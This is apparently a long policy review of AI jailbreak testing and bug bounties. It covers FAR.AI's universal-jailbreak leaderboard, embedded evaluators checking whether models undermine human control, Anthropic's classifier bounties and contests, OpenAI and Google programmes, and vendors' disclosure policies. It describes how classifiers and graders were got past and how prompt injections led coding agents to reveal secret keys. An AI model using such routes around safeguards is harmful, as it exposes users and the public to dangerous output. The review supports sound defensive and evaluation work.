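| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
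| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert did much better than chance. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the expert and the software succeeded in largely the same areas against the same models, and Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective but did not uncover different ones. This is unsurprising, since the expert and the software drew on the same collection of techniques.

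The previous versions of Claude and GPT also yielded no universal jailbreaks. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3, the previous version of Grok, and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did as badly or worse in every other area. A developer that looked only at biology would have thought the new model much safer.

FAR.AI says all the weaknesses it found belong to known classes of attack, and that other developers already use defences against them in their products. These defences include separate filters on requests and answers, and monitors that check a model's reasoning before the user sees anything. Timm and colleagues believe the strongest results came from more than a year of work on such defences. Anthropic introduced one set in May 2025 and OpenAI another in July 2025.

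Many of the attack techniques came from public forums and code repositories, and the defences are publicly described, so Google and SpaceXAI didn't need a confidential report from a competitor to learn about either. Their staff may have missed these jailbreaks, or they may have known about them and put other work first. The leaderboard doesn't show which, because it measures only what was left unfixed. A shared programme would help if staff had missed the jailbreaks, but if they had put other work first, a public ranking may do more to change their priorities.

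### How far to trust the ranking

The gap between the top two models and the bottom two is too large to be due to chance, but a result of zero doesn't mean that no universal jailbreak exists. If three in every thousand of the more than 100 million possible combinations worked against Claude Fable 5, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, because they cost too much to run on this scale. Such attacks can be especially effective against well-defended models, so the top two models' results are probably the less informative ones.

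The test conditions were also slightly less uniform than the launch post suggests. FAR.AI tested Gemini about two weeks before the other three. It initially tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting and the other two at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the medium setting should have put Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage, yet they did best.

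Software graded the answers, and Timm and colleagues compared its grades with human judgments of 600 responses. The software missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The true number of universal jailbreaks may therefore be higher. But nobody systematically checked whether the dangerous answers were accurate, so a successful jailbreak did not necessarily give an attacker working instructions.

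The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so $58 is useful for comparing Grok with Gemini but is not what a newcomer would spend. It also isn't comparable with the cost per reward of Chrome's bounty, because it estimates the cost of running a search, not what a developer would pay a person for a finding.

Rankings like this also go out of date quickly. In August, F5 (2026), which sells security products, likewise ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its own leaderboard. A later version, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranked Grok 4.7 third, Claude Opus 5 fifth and Claude Fable 5.1 seventh. F5 uses a different method, so this doesn't show that Grok would now pass FAR.AI's test. But a company choosing a model in December shouldn't rely on results from July.

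### Outside assessors with inside access

FAR.AI tested the models much as an ordinary paying customer could. Another approach is to have outside evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, does embedded work itself and so has an interest in this conclusion. The argument still seems right, and it applies equally to Anthropic's four incidents.

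In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the sort of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started with a team from METR. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication.

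METR had already shown why it helps to see the private version of a document. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version METR read put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. This wasn't a security flaw, and the public statement wasn't false, but readers without METR's access couldn't tell how close the estimate was to two.

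OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would detect it, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
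- Transluce, a research group that studies AI behaviour, is reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests on site for six weeks, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Assessors can see things like checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but only as far as their task requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, which seems right given whom the findings are mainly for.

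The publication terms matter as much as the access. Apollo Research says that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. Such an embargo is reasonable for a flaw that others could exploit.

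The right to describe what is missing lets readers tell a clean result from an incomplete one, but it is weaker than the right to publish the evidence. An outside expert who doubts Apollo's conclusion may be unable to check it, just as outsiders could do little to check Anthropic's first account of its incidents.

Critics also question whether embedded assessors are outsiders. A month before METR embedded staff at Anthropic, Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic socially and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded assessors to bank supervisors, but this overstates their independence, since a bank can't ask its regulator to leave. Apollo Research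 concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

Embedded assessors add independence and some variety of method, but there are only a few, and so far they have mostly studied how models behave and how well companies monitor them. They won't replace the many people who look for data leaks and jailbreaks in released products. METR may have a further advantage because it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and could notice the same flaw at each. It would still need permission to tell one company what it had learned in confidence at the other.

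## Bounties run by a single AI developer

OpenAI's first bug bounty, opened in 2023, offered $200 to $20,000 for vulnerabilities in its software and nothing for jailbreaks. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company explained that safety issues in a model "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google began paying for bugs in its generative AI products in October 2023 and also excluded jailbreaks.

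In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no tech company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. That slightly overstated the novelty of the offer, because Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* mentions an earlier invite-only programme that paid for such flaws. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now pay for some universal jailbreaks year-round.

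### One bounty from application to fix

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's 2024 bounty in detail. The bounty tested a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet made of two classifiers, AI models trained to recognise harmful material. One checked each request, and the other checked the answer as Claude wrote it and could cut it off partway.

Anthropic received 800 applications through HackerOne and invited 405 people, based on their available time, experience and ethical judgment. Those invited included professors, professional testers and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

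Participants got early access to the guarded model and a description of how the system worked. They had to find a single jailbreak that would make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They submitted the answers they obtained.

A language model graded the submissions. Anthropic had put the same questions to a version of the tested model without safeguards and turned its answers into checklists of key information. A submitted answer earned points for each item it contained and passed if it scored at least half as much as the unprotected model's average answer. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could try once more. The reward rose with the number of questions answered, up to the $15,000 maximum.

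None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail the unguarded model gave, and only nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. Under the half-detail standard, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question, but only four answered the hardest.

Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys about how long people had worked. From these surveys and its usage logs, it estimated that they worked 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which comes to about $20 an hour. The study of browser bounties used a rate of $500 a day for a developer, and at that rate the same hours would have cost about $295,000. This comparison makes the bounty look cheaper than it was, because it leaves out HackerOne's fees, the cost of running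 the model and the time of Anthropic's own staff. It also counts a newcomer's hour as equal to an expert's.

One of the 113 reports did seem to answer every question, but only because a programming error let participants see a little more text after a classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a universal jailbreak, since the classifier had worked. An attacker would not have cared about that distinction, and the report was arguably one of the most useful, because the error was easy to overlook and presumably easy to fix.

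Many other high-scoring reports exploited the grading more than any weakness in the safeguards. For example, a very long answer could collect points through volume alone without being much use. Because payment depended on a checklist, some of the $95,000 probably went to reports that revealed more about the checklist than about the safeguards.

The prototype was unfit for release because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic then built a version that refused about 1.7% and tested both on a sample of the participants' prompts. About 14% of the sampled attacks worked on Claude with only its ordinary safety training, 0.5% worked on the prototype, and even fewer worked on the new version. However, participants had designed those attacks against the prototype, so the test was easier for the new version.

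### An open contest and its successors

Anthropic put an updated system online for a week in February 2025 and let anyone try to break it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader that showed people whether they had passed. There was no prize at first, but on the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

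Nobody cleared every level in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic called borderline universal. Anthropic paid the two advertised prizes and gave extra prizes to the other two finishers, for a total of $55,000.

Anthropic counts 339 participants, but its chart also shows 339 people passing the first level. The count therefore probably excludes everyone who failed that level, and the true success rate may be lower than four in 339.

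| Anthropic's test | Participants | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, 2024 | 183 active | 4,720 | 0 | $95,000 |
| Open contest, February 2025 | 339 | 3,700 | 1 | $55,000 |
| Bounty, May 2025 | – | – | – | – |
| Bounty for Claude Fable 5, 2026 | – | Over 1,000 | 0 | – |

A dash means that Anthropic's announcement gives no figure. The May 2025 bounty offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased Anthropic classifiers running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It closed on 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic (2025) announced that participants would move to a new programme testing Claude Opus 4, but did not say what the participants had found.

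The current version has no closing date. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, people can apply at any time, and accepted participants receive a set of questions about biological threats and free access to the newest model with its live classifiers. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are, and decides the amount at its sole discretion. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

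FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 by random search, if one exists, would cost over $14,000. Without free access, a hunter who searched this way would take a serious risk by paying that much up front for a chance at a $35,000 prize.

### What the results say about the safeguards

The contest and the 2024 bounty are good evidence that classifiers make universal jailbreaks much harder to find. Hundreds of motivated people found only one in more than 8,000 hours, even though they knew the questions and got feedback that a real attacker would lack. The contest also shows that Anthropic needed outside testers. In the company's automated tests, the updated classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and no single technique got answers to all ten test questions. Outside testers then found a universal jailbreak within a week.

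Open entry may explain why the contest succeeded where the invitation-only bounty had found nothing in two months, but so could any of several other differences. The contest's classifiers refused far fewer requests, and it had fewer questions, a narrower subject and instant grading.

A result of zero has the same weakness here as in FAR.AI's random samples. By the same arithmetic, the 1,000 hours spent on Claude Fable 5 can't rule out a rate of one universal jailbreak per 333 hours of work, while the longer 2024 bounty would rule out rates much above one per 1,575 hours. These calculations assume that every hour is equally likely to bring success. In the February contest, all four finishers completed it in the last two days, which suggests that people were learning as they went and that results from the first thousand hours were of little use for predicting the next thousand.

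The skill of the testers matters too. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its bounty for Claude Fable 5 had found no universal jailbreak, but that specialists at the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

A bounty's results also leave out flaws that people find but don't report, either because they want to sell or use them or because the reward isn't worth the paperwork. 0DIN, which runs a bounty for flaws in generative AI, says it already held 11 jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 when a different one made the news. 0DIN has an interest in saying so, and there is no evidence that any of the 11 would have met Anthropic's definition of universal. Still, what Anthropic reported at launch evidently didn't include them.

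Claims made outside a bounty are harder to settle. According to SecurityWeek, when one researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken the same model, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general information. In the bounty, both sides would have started from the same questions and the same model, although Anthropic would still have judged the result.

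### What each developer pays for

OpenAI runs three bounties. The oldest covers ordinary software vulnerabilities. OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 and raised rewards again in November 2026. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), the base reward for an exceptional critical finding is still at most $100,000, and the rest of the $172,000 comes from bonuses for clear reports and for loyalty to the programme.

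Most hunters will never earn $172,000, so the changes to smaller rewards matter more. For findings rated medium, high or critical, the middle of the range is now, on average, over four times what it was, and critical vulnerabilities in core products such as ChatGPT now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a reward and topped up those it had paid in the previous 30 days. Because these hunters didn't lose money by reporting before the increase, hunters should be less inclined to hold back a bug in hope of the next one. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, adds that OpenAI plans an AI-powered security sprint with outside researchers.

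OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. It pays for reports of misuse that may not involve a software vulnerability, such as a prompt injection that takes over someone's AI agent, an agent that does something harmful, or a way around an account ban. A prompt injection must work at least half the time to qualify.

OpenAI's biology bounty most resembles Anthropic's. It began as a series of short contests. The first two, for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in 2025, each offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions and $10,000 for the first team to do so with several jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and covered the model only in the desktop version of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. On 9 July, while that contest was still running, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, added GPT-5.6 and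 doubled the prize to $50,000. It did not say whether anyone had won the $25,000.

Google's bounty resembles OpenAI's safety programme more than the biology contests. Google received over 140 reports in the bounty's first year, according to Brown and Jaycox (2024) in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate for Google's bounties as a whole. Google paid more than $50,000, or about $2,100 for each report that led to a change. The top reward is now $20,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It is for the most serious flaws in Google's most important AI products, such as an attack that makes an assistant take harmful actions on its own.

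| Programme | What it covers | Top reward | Who may enter | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Software vulnerabilities | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone | Ongoing since 2023 |
| OpenAI, safety | Prompt injection, harmful agent actions, evasion of account controls | None announced | Anyone | Ongoing since March 2026 |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Ongoing since July 2026, after short contests |
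| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Ongoing, after short contests |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | None announced | Security researchers; no application announced | Since mid-2026 |
| Google, AI products | Harmful actions, data leaks, theft of models | $20,000 | Anyone | Ongoing since October 2023 |

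Anthropic also has a public bounty for its software, which replaced an unpaid disclosure programme. Under its May 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to answer reports within three business days. Only the first person to report a vulnerability gets paid, and several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause earn one reward. According to Brown and Jaycox, Google excluded jailbreaks from its bounty partly because such rules are hard to apply to variants of a jailbreak. A fixed set of questions avoids part of this problem by defining success, but Anthropic still has to decide whether a universal jailbreak is new.

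### Paying only for universal jailbreaks

Developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because they most fear misuse by people without training. Sharma and colleagues argue that such a person would need reliable, detailed help with many steps to make a weapon, and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. They illustrate this with a multi-step process in which each request has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, like the best participant's six out of ten. With ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer to every one is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

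The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, as they acknowledge. Someone who can try again or combine several jailbreaks will do better than it predicts. The calculation also fits a beginner much better than an expert, who may need help with only one step. A jailbreak that answers a single question could be enough for an expert, yet these bounties would pay little or nothing for it.

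Another weakness of the rule is that a jailbreak can have serious consequences without being universal. Claude Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026. Within three days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards, and the US government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model for almost three weeks, until July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. If so, it was far from universal, and a bounty for universal jailbreaks would probably have paid nothing for it.

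Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It then opened the channel for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne and set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Neither that post nor Anthropic's later post on jailbreak severity mentions payment or limits the channel to universal jailbreaks. The incentives are odd given how much trouble hacking has caused Anthropic, because a hunter can earn $35,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology but has no announced reward for one in hacking.

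Paying for partial success is a sensible compromise. In its 2024 bounty, Anthropic paid for jailbreaks that got answers to some of the questions, and the resulting reports showed which questions its safeguards protected badly. If it had paid only for complete success, it would have had no winner and perhaps very few reports. OpenAI's biology bounty allows smaller awards for partial success, but only at OpenAI's discretion, so a participant with a partial jailbreak can't know whether the report is worth finishing.

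### Who gets in, and for how long

Anthropic says it invites participants so that it can give them timely feedback. Screening also lets a developer share test questions and details of its safeguards with people it has some reason to trust. But an invitation-only programme loses some potential contributions. Fewer than half of the people Anthropic invited in 2024 took an active part, and the roughly 395 applicants who were not accepted might have included people with unusual methods. Maillart and colleagues' study of software bounties suggests that programmes need newcomers.

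Opening a contest to everyone doesn't have to overwhelm the staff. The February contest drew about 3,700 hours of work in a week, compared with 4,720 hours in two months for the invited group, and an automatic grader did most of the checking. It made few mistakes, and Anthropic found that a rerun would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions. But the grader also gave participants a quick way to test and improve their attacks, and an open contest needs questions the developer is willing to make public. The case for invitations is therefore stronger in biology than for prompt injection or leaks of customer data, where anyone can test the product without being told anything dangerous.

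The same contest shows how a short window can mislead. If it had closed after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody had cleared all eight levels. A developer that wants a reassuring result has a reason to stop early, so readers should ask how the developer chose the contest's length and whether participants were still succeeding when it ended.

Short contests can test safeguards before release, when a fix protects everyone, and their deadlines concentrate effort. They also suit the pattern in software bounties, where finds peak within weeks of launch. Year-round programmes catch new techniques and cover new models, but hunters may gradually stop taking part. OpenAI's security bounty now tries to get both benefits by staying open and adding short campaigns, with separate bonuses, for newly launched features. It would make sense for jailbreak bounties to do the same, with extra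 rewards in the first weeks after each new model's release.

### Complaints about pay and secrecy

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six vulnerabilities, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post dates the programme's start to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it publicly. The author thinks the most likely explanation for the few, small rewards is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but adds that too few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish what it accepts and rejects or why.

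The post also argues that OpenAI is far too strict in requiring a prompt injection to work half the time. An attacker who sends the same malicious email to 1,000 people would succeed against 100 of them with a success rate of only 10%.

Developers have a practical reason for such rules, since rare failures are hard to reproduce, as Brown and Jaycox found at Google. If a flaw works half the time, staff have a 97% chance of seeing it in five attempts. If it works once in a hundred times, they need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. But a script can make 300 attempts, and the developer could ask the finder to supply it. A company that offers $100,000 for a software bug seems able to afford a lower threshold for flaws that would do serious harm.

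Secrecy is easier to defend for techniques than for totals. Publishing a working jailbreak could help attackers, and a detailed list of rejected reports might show them where a developer isn't looking. But Google published the number of reports it received, the share that led to changes and the total it paid, and Anthropic published even fuller figures for 2024, without revealing an attack that still worked. OpenAI could do the same for its safety and biology bounties, and Anthropic for the bounties it has run since. Without such figures, hunters can't estimate their odds of being paid, and outsiders can't tell whether a programme gets few reports because few flaws remain or because few hunters are looking.

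## Which flaws developers accept and which they exclude

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run unusually elaborate bounties. For a wider view, Piao and colleagues collected the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, from developers of large models to makers of coding assistants and data science tools. They drew the list from nine product categories maintained by the market research firm Gartner and excluded companies that only put a chatbot on their website.

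For each vendor, the team searched the web, the main bounty platforms and security.txt files, in which many websites list a security contact. About 40% of the vendors ran a bounty, 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme and 8% offered only a contact address. The team found no reporting channel for the other 36% (96 vendors). Some of them may have had one, but an outsider with a flaw to report would probably have missed it too. Only 8% of model providers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms.

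48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. The team split the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by topic. Two people independently sorted the same 100 passages and largely agreed (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82). The team also used archived copies to trace how the policies changed between 2018 and August 2025.

### What the policies cover

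The table shows how many times policies accepted or excluded some of the flaws they named. Model extraction means stealing a model or its weights, data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

| Flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
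| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors are most willing to accept a flaw when their policy describes it as a breach of a familiar security goal, such as controlling who can read data. They accepted 29 of the 32 flaws described this way, but only 25 of the 50 that concerned what a model outputs or reveals in normal use. Model extraction is specific to AI, but vendors accept it in nearly every policy that names it, probably because it threatens their own property.

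Only 11 of the 264 vendors named jailbreaks at all, so three in 11 can't be taken as the industry's acceptance rate. Vendors may also be more likely to name jailbreaks if they want to exclude them. Policies don't always match practice, either. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, even though its policy didn't mention AI vulnerabilities.

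### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. One profile, which they called proactive, covered 46 vendors that had explained how to report AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged such reports and offered guidance such as definitions, examples or testing guides. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, added AI products or flaws to their existing lists with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI at the time, sent AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel.

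The largest group, 115 vendors, had policies that did not mention AI. For 49 of them, the platform hosting the policy had added AI categories to its reporting form. A researcher could therefore file a report under "prompt injection" without knowing whether the vendor would accept it.

The team classed the remaining 103 vendors as restrictive, but 96 of these had no reporting channel. Only seven explicitly refused AI reports, including Tripadvisor and the bank Nubank, which described its exclusion as temporary. These seven and the 46 proactive vendors total 53, slightly more than the 48 that the study counts as mentioning AI, so the boundaries are approximate. A researcher was much more likely to find no rules or no reporting channel than an explicit refusal.

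Being proactive did not mean accepting jailbreaks. Google and Meta both belonged to the most encouraging group and both exclude them.

### Incidents and research

The study also compared the policies with 320 incidents from 2011 to 2024 that involved vendors in the sample. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that journalists, researchers and users contribute to. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content.

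This mismatch is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so it is more likely to include an offensive chatbot than a data leak that the company quietly fixed. Bounties are also most useful for flaws that take skill to find, and ordinary users come across false or offensive answers without being paid to look. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track all of these problems through dedicated reporting channels and monitoring of use, though they don't argue that bounties should cover them all.

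Academic research resembled the policies more closely. The team examined 260 AI papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. Over half dealt with technical attacks such as model extraction, data poisoning and inputs designed to fool a model, as one would expect at security conferences.

Policies generally came after the research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample said it accepted such reports until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection. Asana, which makes project management software, accepted reports of it in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. A vendor might have accepted AI reports under its general terms before its policy mentioned them.

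### The reasons vendors give

Eight vendors excluded AI flaws because they had no demonstrable impact, seven because they were expected behaviour, five because they were hard to reproduce and two because no patch was possible. Google also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Each of these reasons is sensible for some reports but can also exclude a serious flaw.

Skyscanner, for example, described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has a mode in which it edits files without asking first, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic says that the user who turned the mode on is responsible for this and that it does not count as a vulnerability. That seems fair when the user asked for the edits, but less convincing when an outsider's hidden text caused them, because the user did not agree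 to let a stranger direct Claude.

A company can also turn a flaw into expected behaviour by documenting it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that researcher Aonan Guan found prompt injections that could make three companies' coding agents reveal secret keys. Anthropic rated the flaw in its agent critical, added to the security advice in its documentation and paid $100. Its current bounty policy offers $100 for reports that lead the company to document a risk. A warning helps users who read it, but others remain exposed to the flaw.

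Asana excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact". One way to judge impact is by what an attacker gains beyond existing tools. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, for instance, excluded harmful answers that were already available online. By this standard, the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 that Amazon's researchers found had little impact. It led the model to write code demonstrating one attack, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

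Yet the same jailbreak led to export controls and the model's withdrawal, so a developer has reason to want such reports even if it wouldn't pay much for them. Developers also often can't judge a flaw's impact until they have received the report and tested other models, so impact is a better criterion for deciding rewards than for rejecting reports.

Reproducibility depends partly on how hard the developer tries. When Guan reported the prompt injection in GitHub's Copilot agent, GitHub initially called it a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce". These explanations are hard to reconcile, since somebody must have seen an issue for it to be known. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, paid Guan $500 in March 2026. The Next Web doesn't explain why GitHub changed its position, but its first answer was evidently not a reliable indication of whether the flaw was real. Four of the most encouraging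 vendors in the study made exceptions for flaws that a researcher could reproduce or prove convincingly, which is better than excluding a whole category because some reports fail.

Google's point about the user's own session distinguishes a jailbreak from a typical data leak. If someone tricks a chatbot into being rude to them, nobody else is harmed. But some answers are dangerous outside the conversation. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the only response was automated. Google's reasoning would exclude this report because no other customer's account was at risk, even though the potential victims were the public. That reasoning holds only if a security programme exists just to protect customers and the company,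 but developers' own safeguards against weapons help show that they accept a wider duty.

The lack of a patch is the weakest reason for excluding a flaw. OpenAI's first bounty excluded jailbreaks for this reason, but Anthropic needed less than three weeks to train the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. Anthropic thinks that making any model fully robust is probably impossible, but a partial repair can still be worth making. If no repair is available, the people exposed have more need to know about the flaw. Anthropic's draft severity scale accordingly lets assessors raise a jailbreak's rating when there is no near-term mitigation.

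Developers can also deal with slow repairs without excluding a class of flaws. Anthropic is working on a broad fix for vulnerabilities that bypass Claude Code's requests for permission to run commands. It still welcomes reports of them, but warns that it will probably close a report as a duplicate if the fix will cover the flaw. Hunters then know they may not be paid, and Anthropic can learn of cases its fix would miss.

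Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may also avoid acknowledging a reported jailbreak for a legal reason that no company would put in a policy. A record of the report might later help someone suing the developer to prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who have warned of this incentive, but no case in which it demonstrably led a developer to ignore a report.

### Do jailbreaks belong in a bounty?

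Google has given the most detailed argument against paying for jailbreaks. In October 2025 it moved its AI rewards into a separate programme that excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google still wants reports of these problems but doesn't consider a bounty "the right format" for them. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that the feedback buttons inside Google's products record details, such as the model version and the user's context, that its safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training".

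Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that repairs need not take so long, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also tried two of Google's feedback tools. One let them mark an answer as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and could not track the report. The other, for legal complaints, came with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to describe a jailbreak method.

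Their last complaint weakens Google's argument the most. Feedback on one answer may be ideal for reporting a hallucination, because the conversation contains most of what the developer needs. But if a developer sees only one bad answer produced by a universal jailbreak, it may train the model to refuse that request while the jailbreak still works on others.

The evidence on repair time partly supports both sides. Anthropic fixed the Amazon jailbreak quickly, but it already had classifiers to retrain and had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the model's launch. FAR.AI likewise credited the best results in its July 2026 tests to more than a year of work on defences. So defences may take a long time to build, as Google says, but once they exist, a report of a new jailbreak method can be useful within weeks. Anthropic's fix still counts as evidence of this, although FAR.AI, which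 Gleave heads, would probably benefit if developers sought more outside testing.

Even if every repair took a year, that would not justify giving researchers only a feedback button, because a developer can acknowledge reports and accept technical detail without paying for them. Anthropic does this for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, in a programme that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe as unpaid and open to anyone. Google's objections are stronger against paying for every jailbreak than against accepting detailed reports of the most serious ones.

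### Changes since August 2025

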